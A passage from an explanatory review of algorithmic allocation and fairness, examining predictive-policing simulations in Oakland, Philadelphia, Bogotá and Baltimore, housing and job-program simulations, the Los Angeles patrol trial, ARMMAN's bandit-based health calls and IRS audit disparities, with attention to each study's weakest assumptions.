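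This caution is necessary because a small change in the rules can reverse the result. In the attention environment, six units at one site lower its rate six times as much as one unit does. A site's rate might instead fall by 0.1 whenever it gets any attention, because a second inspector adds nothing to the first one's effect on the owners. Putting all six units on one of five sites would then raise the total rate by 0.3 per round instead of lowering it by 0.2, and the greedy rule would fail with five sites as well as with ten. An agency can't learn from the simulation which assumption is closer to the truth for its own restaurants.

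Toy environments are much more useful for disproving general claims. The ten-site experiment shows that a rule can work well in one setting and fail when the number of sites doubles. The reversal in A-PPO's ranking likewise shows that a policy can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. The simulated sites don't need to resemble real ones for these results to hold, since a single counterexample refutes a claim that something always works.

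In a simulation, the researcher can also count the missed incidents and rerun the same situation with a different decision. ML-fairness-gym suggests using this to test whether an outside auditor could detect unfairness from the observed data alone. For example, a researcher could hide the missed incidents from an auditing method, use it to estimate the gap between two sites, and compare the estimate with the true gap. If the method fails even when incidents follow a known Poisson distribution, an agency has little reason to trust it with real inspection records.

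The software's makers decided against publishing rankings of methods because different ideas of fairness are hard to compare. They encourage researchers to report several measures and to publish their settings and random seeds so that others can repeat the experiments. Yu and colleagues caution that their own policies are optimal only for the specified reward and fairness measure, and that the best way to reduce a measured gap may not be the most socially acceptable one. In the attention environment, an allocator could narrow the gap in discovery rates by finding fewer incidents at the better-served sites, and this would count as an improvement on the fairness measure.

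## Simulations on recorded data

Some researchers use real police, housing or employment records to simulate what would have happened if attention had been divided differently, instead of choosing every number themselves as in a toy environment. To judge the result, they also need to know what actually happened, including incidents that nobody recorded. The source of this information is usually a study's weakest point.

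### Drug policing in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) estimates where drug crime really occurred in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac built an artificial population with the same demographics as the city, then used a national health survey that asks people about drug use to estimate the number of drug users in every square of a map.

In the police records, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city and mostly followed population density.

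Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm, which predicts the next day's crime rate in each square from past incidents, on the police records. They recorded which squares it would have flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced this targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same for all groups. This part of the study included no feedback, so the algorithm only reproduced a difference already in the records.

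A second simulation of the same year added feedback by increasing recorded incidents by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere then kept growing. The 20% increase is an assumption, but a milder one than the urn model's, because squares without extra patrols keep all their recorded incidents. If the algorithm simply averaged past counts, a square that police targeted every day would end up 20% above its original rate and stay there.

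Lum and Isaac answer several objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, a human rights research group. One objection is that their estimate shows where drug users live, while the police record where they catch people. They reply that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or social settings. But about a third of the incidents didn't involve possession, and people may well sell drugs far from home. Another objection is that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime. Lum and Isaac chose drugs because they could compare the police records with a health survey. The Markup (2021), a news organization, notes that the study didn't involve any actual PredPol predictions, so it is evidence about an algorithm and a set of records, not about what a police force did.

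The weakest assumption is that drug use rates from a national survey apply to Oakland. If people in the two heavily policed areas used more drugs than demographically similar people elsewhere, the estimate for those areas would be too low. But this error would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

### Longer feedback in the same city

Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their urn model and their correction for it. They compared the Oakland area that had the most recorded drug incidents with two others:

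| Area | Recorded incidents at the start | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most recorded incidents | 609 | 3.69 |
| Next most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The top area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the randomly chosen one, but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. If visits were divided in proportion to estimated drug use, the top area would get 56.7% of them when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the randomly chosen area.

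They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 days for each pair. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave every ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. When the urn contained only discovered incidents, the top area ended up with all the visits in both pairs. When reported and discovered incidents counted equally, the error shrank but didn't disappear. With the correction, which discards more of the incidents discovered in heavily visited areas, the top area's share appeared to converge to 56.7% in one pair and 61.0% in the other.

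Forgetting old records probably speeds up the runaway, because new records continue to carry as much weight. If each visit adds the average number of incidents, the top area's share of the total for the top two areas rises from 62% to about 94% in 1,000 days with forgetting, but only to about 70% without it. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without forgetting, though by this calculation the top area should then take much longer to get all the visits.

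Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's algorithm itself, simulating one year 300 times. Each day the algorithm learned from the previous 180 days, and the officer was more likely to go to the area with the higher predicted rate. Without the correction, the predictions varied widely from run to run and didn't approach the true shares. Adding reported incidents didn't solve the problem. When they applied the correction by filtering the discovered incidents before giving them to the algorithm, its predictions stayed around the true shares but were still noisy.

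The weakest assumption in these runs is that officers and residents both record drug use at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues call this generous, and it is especially implausible for residents, since people who use drugs at home have little reason to call the police. The experiment shows that the correction can work on a realistic algorithm without changing its internal code, but not that it would recover the true pattern of drug use from Oakland's actual records.

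### Fairness and finds in Philadelphia

Elzayn and colleagues tested their fair allocation method on crimes reported to the Philadelphia police between 2006 and 2016. They excluded the airport, the parks and two dissolved districts. The remaining 21 districts together averaged 564 reported incidents a day, with 43.5 in District 15 and 11.35 in District 1. Elzayn and colleagues used the daily counts as the true distribution of crime and assumed precise discovery.

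They first calculated how many finds a fairness limit would lose for an allocator that already knew these distributions. With 50 officers, it lost none once districts' discovery rates could differ by 10 percentage points. With 400 officers, the limit could be as tight as 4 points without losing any.

The result for 50 officers is less impressive than it sounds. With 564 incidents a day, almost every officer finds a crime in any district, so many ways of dividing the officers find about the same number of crimes. Fifty officers can also find only about 9% of all incidents, so a district could get no officers without breaking a 10-point cap, as long as no other district's rate was above 10%. The result for 400 officers is more informative because they can find up to 71% of incidents, so a 4-point cap does restrict how they can be divided. One reason fairness reduces the number of crimes found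 so little is probably that the districts' counts follow similar, roughly Poisson patterns, and theory predicts a small reduction in that case.

With more officers, fairness usually reduced discoveries by a smaller proportion. But for caps between 3 and 4 points, the proportion lost was larger with 200 officers than with 100. Because officers are indivisible, the extra 100 did not help them find more under a fair division.

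In a second experiment, the allocator had to learn the distributions from its own finds over 2,000 simulated days. With 500 officers and a cap of 5 points, the number of crimes found quickly approached the best possible level, but the gap between districts took longer to reach its target, probably because small errors affect fairness more. Moving one officer into District 1 can change its discovery rate by several percentage points, but it changes the city's total finds by less than one crime a day.

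The allocator underestimated the crime rate in every district, but its estimates followed the true rates closely enough (correlation 0.9975) that it still divided the officers correctly. With fewer officers, more of the counts were censored, so the learned divisions were further from the best ones.

The simulation also hides information that real police already have. Residents reported many of these crimes themselves, so a real department wouldn't need 2,000 days of patrols to learn how many reports each district produces. The method would be most useful for offenses that nobody reports, which the dataset doesn't include.

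### Unequal reporting in Bogotá and elsewhere

Reports from victims may seem safer than arrests, because they don't depend on where officers go. Researchers have tested this with data from Bogotá, Colombia. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) describes a prediction tool for the city's police. Like PredPol, the tool assumes that each crime temporarily makes others nearby more likely.

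In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2021), Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used a model of this kind to generate artificial crimes across Bogotá. They then removed crimes so that the number in each district matched the share of residents who had been victims of crime. From this full list, they made a shorter list of reported crimes by keeping only the share that victims in each district would report.

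Two prediction methods trained on the reported crimes, one like the Bogotá tool and one a simple moving average, both predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there was. For example, suppose East has 100 robberies and victims report 60, while West has 150 and victims report 30. The records show twice as many robberies in East as in West, although West actually has 50% more.

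This simulation had no patrols and no feedback, so the distortion was present from the first day. Its weakest assumption is that a statistical model can substitute for a complete record of real crimes, which nobody has. However, the main result hardly depends on the model's details, because any method that learns only from reported crimes will underestimate crime in a district where people report a smaller share of it.

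Unequal reporting may be a bigger problem than feedback for most types of crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures that attribute about 80% of crime reports to victims and witnesses and about 6% to police at the scene. If discovered incidents had a weight of 6% in the urn model and residents reported accurately, Oakland's top area would get 56.9% of the visits when paired with the runner-up, close to its true share of 56.7%. Drug offenses are different because they often have no victim to call the police.

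A reported crime enters the data only if the police record it. The same paper cites research from Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. The paper treats underreporting and under-recording as a single problem because police forces almost never provide the data to separate them.

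*A Comparative Simulation Study* reviews another experiment, in which Brantingham altered real crime records to imitate biased officers. He removed or added between 2% and 20% of the crimes and checked how much the prediction model's parameters changed. Removing crimes had a noticeable effect only when the bias was substantial, but adding 10% was enough to have one.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) shows how much results can differ between cities. In Baltimore, PredPol and an older mapping method, both trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, tended to send a larger share of officers to white neighborhoods as the feedback continued, which is the opposite of the pattern in Oakland.

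The Baltimore simulation also compared predictive policing with hot spots policing, the simpler practice of patrolling areas with high past crime counts. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the more biased method over several years. A city that gives up prediction software still has to decide where to send its officers, and Lum and Isaac note that human analysts have often used the same records with similarly unequal results.

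### Services for homeless households

Outside policing, people more often want the attention. In the dissertation *Towards Fair Sequential Resource Allocation*, Kumar (2025) simulated how to divide four services (prevention, emergency shelter, transitional housing and rapid rehousing) among 13,940 households seeking help with homelessness. There was exactly one place per household, but only 846 places were for rapid rehousing. Kumar used earlier researchers' estimates of each household's chance of becoming homeless again after each service.

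The simulated allocator assigned households in monthly batches. Without a fairness rule, it chose the assignments with the lowest total risk, and the average household had a 24.4% chance of becoming homeless again. To make groups more equal, Kumar changed the score of each possible assignment to

$$(1-p) + \beta\,(\bar z - z)(p - z),$$

where $p$ is the household's risk with that service, $z$ is the past average risk in its group, $\bar z$ is the average across groups, and $\beta$ is the weight on fairness. The allocator then chose the assignments with the highest total score.

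Suppose the average risk across groups is 24%, and a household would have a 10% risk with one service and a 30% risk with another. Without the adjustment, the better service scores 0.2 higher. If the household belongs to a group with an average risk of 30% and $\beta$ is 25, the adjustment increases the difference to 0.5, so the household is more likely to get the better service.

Kumar tried this with 38 ways of dividing households into groups and also tested versions that used only the positive or only the negative adjustments. For each grouping, he reported the most equal result that raised the average risk by less than 5%. He measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all groups have the same average risk:

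| Grouping | Inequality without the adjustment | Best reduction in inequality | Increase in average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.018 | 96% | 2.3% |
| Race | 0.111 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ethnicity | 0.175 | 28% | 0.2% |
| Housing status on arrival | 0.194 | 47% | 3.9% |

The largest of these reductions was in inequality by gender, which was small to begin with. It would result in about 77 additional returns to homelessness among the 13,940 households. The method had almost no effect on inequality by race, which was initially six times as large. Kumar suggests that the outcome depends on how each characteristic relates to the estimated risks, but leaves the exact cause to further experiments.

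The formula can also narrow a gap by making better-off groups worse off. If the household in the example belongs to a group with an average risk of 18%, the service that leaves it with a 30% risk scores 0.88 and the better one scores 0.78. The allocator would choose the worse service for that household even if nobody else needed the better one. This happens whenever $\beta(\bar z - z)$ is above 1. In the housing-status example, all three versions moved the groups' average risks toward the middle, as Kumar intended. An agency using this method would probably want to forbid assignments that harm one household without helping another.

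The weakest assumption is that the estimated risks are correct. The allocator uses them to choose the assignments, and Kumar uses the same estimates to judge the results, so the simulation can't reveal errors in them. Kumar also selected the best fairness weight for each grouping after seeing the results, whereas an agency would have to choose it in advance. Each household appears only once, so the study covers fairness across successive batches but not the effect of helping the same people repeatedly.

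### Job programs and the gender gap

*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) uses Swiss employment records from 2003 to test whether fair predictions lead to fair outcomes. In the data, 43.6% of unemployed women and 39.7% of unemployed men stayed unemployed for at least a year, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

They first estimated how each of six job programs, or no program, would affect each person's chance of long-term unemployment. They then predicted each person's risk from information available at registration. One version of the predictions had no fairness constraint. Another had to come close to equal opportunity, meaning that the model should identify the same share of women as of men among those who would become long-term unemployed. The simulated agency assigned people in order of predicted risk, highest first,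 and gave each person the most effective program that still had room.

The simulation covered 32,148 people and produced these rates of long-term unemployment:

| Program places | Constraint on predictions | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | None | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| As in 2003 | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | None | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
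| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The fairness constraint made the gap larger. Women had higher predicted risks, largely because they were more likely to stay unemployed, so without the constraint they got more of the effective places. The constraint made women's scores more like men's, which moved places from women to men. A constraint requiring similar average predictions for women and men also produced larger gaps. Zezulka and Genin conclude that an agency should forecast the effects of such constraints on people's lives before using them, but not that the constraints always do harm.

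The simulations also included a plan based on an Austrian proposal, which puts people with middling prospects first because the others supposedly gain too little from help. This plan led to the same overall rate of long-term unemployment as helping the highest-risk people first (38.6% with the original number of places), but a slightly larger gender gap. The simulations therefore gave no efficiency reason to withhold help from people with the worst prospects.

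These results depend on how well the researchers can estimate the programs' effects from past decisions. On average, computer courses appeared to lower the risk of long-term unemployment by 11 percentage points, while job-search programs appeared to raise it by 3. If caseworkers sent their most motivated clients to computer courses, and the records don't fully capture motivation, the courses look better than they are. Zezulka and Genin had unusually detailed records, including the caseworkers' assessments of their clients, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

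The results for five times as many places depend on another strong assumption, that a program works as well for many people as for a few. If a course mainly helps its graduates get jobs that other applicants would have had, expanding it will achieve much less. The simulation also leaves out feedback, though some of the people the agency helps will eventually lose their jobs and return.

### Rides to court

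Equal spending can also conflict with good outcomes. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) considered a hypothetical program that offers people free rides to court, since missing a court date can lead to jail. Using records of 65,193 court dates from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, they estimated each client's chance of appearing without a ride.

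The simulated program gave rides to the clients whose attendance would improve most per dollar, which favored people who lived near the courthouse. With a budget of $50,000 a year, it would spend an average of $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tended to live farther away.

Equal spending would reduce this difference but would also buy fewer rides. The researchers assumed a price of $5 per mile in each direction, so a round trip costs $40 for someone who lives four miles away and $100 for someone who lives ten miles away. A thousand dollars pays for 25 of the shorter trips or 10 of the longer ones. If each client has a 75% chance of appearing without a ride and always appears with one, the shorter trips would prevent about six missed court dates and the longer ones between two and three.

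Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that nobody can settle this trade-off with a general rule, so an agency should ask the people concerned what they prefer. They showed 297 Americans five ways of dividing rides between Black and white clients in an invented county where Black clients lived farther from court. Most respondents would accept more missed appearances to spend more on Black clients, but they disagreed widely about how many. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on average, though opinions varied a lot within each party.

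The simulation's weakest assumption is that everyone who gets a ride attends court. Some clients miss court because of work, childcare or a forgotten date, and a ride won't help all of them, so it overestimates the benefit of rides. If transport is a more common obstacle for people who live far away, the overestimate is smaller for them, and the conflict between equal spending and attendance is probably weaker than it appears.

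### When the records serve as the truth

Several of these studies treat records as the truth, although the records depend partly on earlier attention and reporting. Suppose District 1 in Philadelphia has 22.7 crimes a day but residents report only half of them, so the simulation counts 11.35. If officers find eight crimes a day, the simulated discovery rate is about 70%, while the true rate is about 35%. An allocator could make all the simulated rates equal and still leave this district with half the true discovery rate of the others. Running the simulation longer or adding more detailed data about the reported crimes wouldn't reveal the mistake.

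Records of social programs have a similar limitation. Swiss employment data cover people who registered as unemployed, and the housing data cover households that sought help. If members of one group often don't apply, a simulated program can treat all applicants fairly and still miss much of the need in that group. The records also show what happened to each applicant only after the service they received, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened after the others.

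A simulation is more convincing when its measure of the truth comes from a different source than the data that guide the allocation. The Oakland study used a health survey for this, and the Bogotá study used information on victims. Two recent projects take other approaches. The first, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026), groups districts with similar crime patterns and looks for any whose reporting differs from that of its peers. The results can show an auditor where to look, but according to the paper they neither estimate the missing crimes nor prove what caused a disparity. Because the method also uses the crime records to learn which districts are similar, it could miss underreporting that affects a whole group.

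*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) is a simulation of Bolivia, calibrated with survey data, that counts crimes and police reports separately. In this model, people are more likely to report a crime if they trust the authorities. A reform that improves trust can therefore increase recorded crime even if the number of victims stays the same. An allocator that used only these records would then send more police.

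Separate counts require survey data from the places the allocator is choosing between. Lum and Isaac point out that the main US survey of crime victims estimates unreported crime for the whole country, so it does little to show whether one neighborhood reports less crime than another.

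## Randomized trials in the field

Randomized trials can measure directly what simulations on recorded data estimate, but few trials have compared ways of dividing attention. The main ones concern police patrols in Los Angeles and health workers' phone calls to mothers in India.

### Police patrols in Los Angeles

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested an algorithm in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Lum and Isaac later simulated the same algorithm in Oakland using drug arrests, but in Los Angeles it learned from reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each day, the algorithm and a crime analyst separately marked 20 squares, each 150 meters wide, on a map for each patrol shift. A random draw then decided which map the officers received. The maps looked alike, and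 officers didn't know there were two kinds. Commanders encouraged them to spend their spare time on patrol in the marked squares.

Over 510 days, the algorithm's squares contained 4.2% of the target crimes and the analysts' squares 2.2%. Mohler and colleagues estimated that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's squares prevented about one crime, a reduction of 7.4% at average patrol levels. The estimated reduction for the analysts' squares was 3.5%, and both estimates were too uncertain to show that one method prevented more crime than the other. The 7.4% compares patrolling the algorithm's squares with not patrolling them, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents it as an advantage over the analysts' maps.

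The 7.4% figure also depends on patrol time, which was not randomized. Officers probably had more spare time on quiet days, which would make patrols look more effective than they were. A simpler comparison is the number of target crimes per day. Based on the published counts, there were 5.6 per day on both algorithm and analyst days in the Foothill division, 8.4 on both in Southwest, and 8.7 on algorithm days compared with 8.9 on analyst days in North Hollywood.

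Two of the researchers had founded PredPol, the company that sold the algorithm, and three others advised it. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* mentions this conflict of interest. It also reports that a randomized trial of another prediction model, in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Mohler and colleagues didn't report effects by ethnic group.

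### Arrests on algorithm days and analyst days

Three years later, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used the same trial to compare arrests. Each group's share of the arrests was similar on both kinds of day:

| Division | Black: analyst / algorithm days | Latino: analyst / algorithm days | White: analyst / algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|
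| Foothill | 11.5% / 10.8% | 68.9% / 69.2% | 19.6% / 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | 14.9% / 14.9% | 57.4% / 57.5% | 27.6% / 27.6% |
| Southwest | 66.4% / 67.3% | 29.7% / 30.0% | 3.9% / 2.7% |

A statistical test found no significant difference across the three divisions. The largest relative change was in Southwest, where officers arrested 110 white people on analyst days and 73 on algorithm days. A change that large would be unlikely by chance in a single comparison, but it is less surprising as one of nine comparisons.

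These totals are a weak test of the maps, because officers made nearly all the arrests outside the marked squares. The squares accounted for 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days. Arrests inside them roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days. In Southwest's squares, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at six. The Black share of arrests there rose from 70% to 76%. The test again found no significant difference between the methods, but with so few arrests, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

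Brantingham and colleagues point out that the algorithm's squares also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same for both methods in two divisions and lower for the algorithm in Foothill. This suggests that putting a square on the algorithm's map didn't make officers quicker to arrest people there.

Even exactly equal arrest shares under the two methods wouldn't show that either is fair. Suppose a group commits 30% of the offenses but accounts for 60% of the arrests on both kinds of day. The trial would find no difference, although members of this group would face 3.5 times as many arrests per offense as everyone else. In Los Angeles, the same officers made the arrests under both methods, and both maps drew on the same crime reports, so any bias that the methods shared would cancel out of the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't determine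 whether the arrests were biased. It also leaves out stops and searches that didn't lead to an arrest, and arrests make up only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public.

### Why the trial could miss a feedback loop

The trial lasted between 167 and 239 days in each division, which is short for a process that may take years. If a feedback loop widened a gap by 1% a month, the gap would more than triple in ten years. In eight months it would grow by only about 8%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. The algorithm also learned from the previous 365 days of crime reports, so even at the end of the longest run, about a third of its data came from before the trial.

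Running the trial for longer wouldn't solve the problem, because both methods used the same records. If patrols on an algorithm day changed which crimes entered the records, the algorithm and the analyst would both work from the altered records the next morning. This feedback would affect both kinds of day, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Mohler and colleagues suggest separating the methods with buffer days or switching between them by the week. This would reduce any lingering effect of patrols on offenders, but both methods would still use the same records.

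Daily averages also don't show how attention accumulates in particular places. In Southwest, 62% of the algorithm's squares were on its map again 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analysts' squares. Two methods could therefore give every ethnic group the same share of patrols each day, even if one sends officers to the same few blocks for months.

The trial was also unlikely to produce the runaway loop in Ensign and colleagues' proof, because victims report most burglaries and car thefts regardless of where officers are. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if police use data on arrests or on offenses that officers can choose whether to pursue. To test for the runaway loop, a city would have to assign whole districts to different methods for several years and keep each method's records separate.

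### Choosing which mothers to call

The Indian trials concern attention that people generally want. ARMMAN, a nonprofit, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages about health. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line, and around 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more women than the workers can call.

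*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that chose which women to call each week. The method is named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A player with many machines has to decide which ones to play, and here each woman is like one machine. The bandits are *restless* because they change even when nobody plays them, just as a woman may start or stop listening even if nobody calls her.

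The program puts each woman in one of two states. She is engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and otherwise she is not. For each woman, the program estimates the chance of being engaged next week from either state, with and without a call. Suppose two women have stopped listening:

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning next week without a call | 10% | 50% |
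| Chance of returning next week with a call | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of staying engaged from week to week | 90% | 60% |
| Extra weeks of engagement from one call | 1.5 | 0.33 |

A call raises each woman's chances by 30 percentage points next week. The effect lasts much longer for the first woman, because she rarely returns on her own but usually stays once she does. A program that counted only next week's effect would rate the two calls equally.

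Finding the best long-run plan for thousands of women is computationally very hard, so the program ranks them by a score called the *Whittle index*. Imagine that the program earns a bonus $\lambda$ whenever it doesn't call a woman. Her index is the smallest bonus that makes calling and not calling equally attractive:

$$W(s)=\inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,\text{no call})=Q_\lambda(s,\text{call})\}.$$

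Here $s$ is her current state, and $Q_\lambda$ is the expected long-run total of engaged weeks and bonuses, with later weeks counting for less. Each week, health workers call the women with the highest indexes.

The index measures how much a call is likely to help, which can differ from how much a woman needs help. Someone who shares a phone and can rarely answer it may miss the most information and still have a low index. The program had too little data to estimate each woman's chances separately, so it grouped past participants with similar listening patterns into 40 clusters and assigned new women to clusters using details such as age, education, income and language. In the first week of the trial, it chose women from only four clusters.

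### What the calls achieved

Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three equal groups for seven weeks in 2021. Health workers called about 225 women a week in each of two groups. They followed the program's choices in one group and the order of enrollment in the other. The third group got no such calls. The researchers counted engagement drops, which are roughly the weeks of listening lost compared with the start.

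The group without calls had 1,944 drops. The program's calls prevented 622 of them, or 32%, and calls in order of enrollment prevented 101, or 5%. The difference between the program and no calls was statistically significant ($p = 0.044$). The evidence that the program was better than calling in order of enrollment was weaker ($p = 0.098$), and this comparison matters most for choosing between allocation rules.

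*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the five-year project, describes a second trial that compared two ways of training the program. In this trial, 9,000 women took part for six weeks. The original version learned to predict the women's behavior as accurately as possible. The new version used *decision-focused learning*, which adjusts the predictions so that the resulting calls do more to improve listening, because prediction errors only matter if they change who gets a call. The group without calls had 1,765 engagement drops. With 300 calls a week each, the new version prevented 560 drops and the original prevented 181.

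*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which tested whether more listening leads to healthier behavior. The trial included 34,453 women, and calls were made between February and April 2024. Each woman could get at most one call, and the control group got none. Average listening rose by 3.6% among women who received calls and fell by 8.5% among comparable women in the control group.

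Interviewers later asked women in both groups about their health. In the first two of the three enrollment cohorts, 30.6% of the women who had received a call were still taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24.4% in the control group ($p = 0.041$). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% ($p = 0.098$). The third cohort showed no significant differences, which Dasgupta and colleagues attribute to women in that cohort listening more from the start.

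This evidence of healthier behavior is tentative. The researchers compared answers to 22 questions, so they could expect about one difference with a $p$-value below 0.05 by chance, and they found two. The second was on a question about the baby's birth weight, where an answer counted as correct if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kilograms. This measures the baby's weight rather than whether the mother knew it, and 99% of the women in both groups said they did. Among the women a health worker called, the comparison included only those who answered. The control group received no such call, so it could not be restricted in the same way. Women who answer such calls may be more likely to take supplements anyway. Everyone in the comparison answered the later survey call, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

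### Who got the calls and who benefited

None of the three ARMMAN trials reports the effect of the calls by income, education or language:

| Trial | What chance decided | Size and length | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2011–2013 | Algorithm's or analyst's map each day | 510 days | Arrests by ethnic group |
| ARMMAN, 2021 | Program's calls, calls in order or no calls | 23,003 women, 7 weeks | None reported |
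| ARMMAN, two versions of the program | Original version, new version or no calls | 9,000 women, 6 weeks | None reported |
| ARMMAN, 2024 | Program's calls or no calls | 34,453 women, 11 weeks of calls | None reported |

*Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports some results by group from the program's regular use, which began in April 2022. Women with little or no formal education were 2.8% of those enrolled but 5.5% of those called. Households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those called. ARMMAN wanted to favor these women, but the program had no rule requiring it, so a retrained version might choose differently. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) explains that the researchers used education and income as signs of disadvantage because ARMMAN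 doesn't collect information on caste or religion.

These figures describe who received attention but don't measure who benefited. To measure benefit, Verma and colleagues compared 5,000 women with a similar group that got no calls, and grouped the women by how much they had listened before. Over three months, the quarter who had listened least gained an average of 39 seconds of listening each, compared with 12 seconds across all the women. The calls helped the least engaged women most, but the gains were small compared with the length of a single message, which is one or two minutes.

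This comparison may leave out the women who were served worst. The program excludes anyone who hasn't listened to a message for six weeks, since many of these numbers are wrong or out of service. In the 2024 trial, researchers removed 14,483 of the 34,453 registered women as inactive. Some of these women may have lost access to a phone, and if they were poorer than those who remained, the comparison would understate the gap between rich and poor.

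### Adding fairness to restless bandits

Several researchers have tried to build fairness into the method. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, add constraints meant to ensure that different people or communities are represented among those who get attention. They report that this worsens overall results only slightly. But *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) argues that such constraints treat everyone alike, although people respond differently.

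In *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) instead maximize either the result for the worst-off group or Nash welfare. In three simulated settings, including a digital health program, their methods were several times more equitable than the standard one without a drastic loss of total benefit.

The loss from fairness depends on how differently the groups respond to calls. The ARMMAN trials didn't test any of these fairness rules, so they didn't measure how large the loss would be in practice.

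A trial that measured effects by group would have to be much larger. Mate and colleagues needed about 15,300 women in two trial arms to detect the overall effect of the program's calls. Suppose half the women were poorer and half were better off, and the calls' effect differed between these halves by as much as the overall effect. Detecting this difference with the same confidence would take about four times as many women, or 61,000, because each half's estimate would use only half the data and the comparison would combine the errors of both estimates.

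Measuring a long-run gap would also require following several cohorts of women, because each woman leaves the program a year after giving birth. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) reports that the model tested in January 2022 was trained on data from the 2021 trial, and the model tested that May on data from the January trial. If each model selects only certain kinds of women for calls, the next has little data on how the others respond and may keep passing them over. The 2021 trial also called women in order of enrollment, which provides some of the missing data. A trial could measure this feedback by running two allocation rules side by side for several years and retraining each only on data from its own calls.

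## Records of systems in use

Some agencies have divided attention for decades, and their records cover much longer periods than any of these trials. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, is especially useful to study because it also audits a small random sample of taxpayers every year, so researchers can compare the people it chose to audit with the people it could have chosen.

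### How the IRS divides its audits

In tax enforcement, the unit of attention is an audit, which few people want. For tax year 2014, the IRS audited 780,627 of about 148 million individual returns, or 0.53%. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses these returns to compare audit rates for Black and non-Black taxpayers. Elzayn had earlier led the work on learning a fair division of police officers with a different team; the audit team included staff from the IRS and the Treasury.

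Many audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. If the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the government pays the difference. About 31 million households receive it, and it costs $64 billion a year. The rules are complicated, especially those about children, who must be related to the taxpayer in certain ways and live with them for more than half the year. By most estimates, about a quarter of the money is paid improperly.

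In 2014, the IRS audited about 1.4% of the people who claimed the earned income tax credit and 0.3% of everyone else. The difference goes back to a political deal in 1997, when House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement.

Nearly all EITC audits happen by mail. The IRS asks for documents and generally rejects the claim if it gets no answer by the deadline. In about two-thirds of cases, it holds back the refund until the audit ends, which can cause hardship even if the claim turns out to be correct.

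### Estimating the gap without data on race

The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighborhood:

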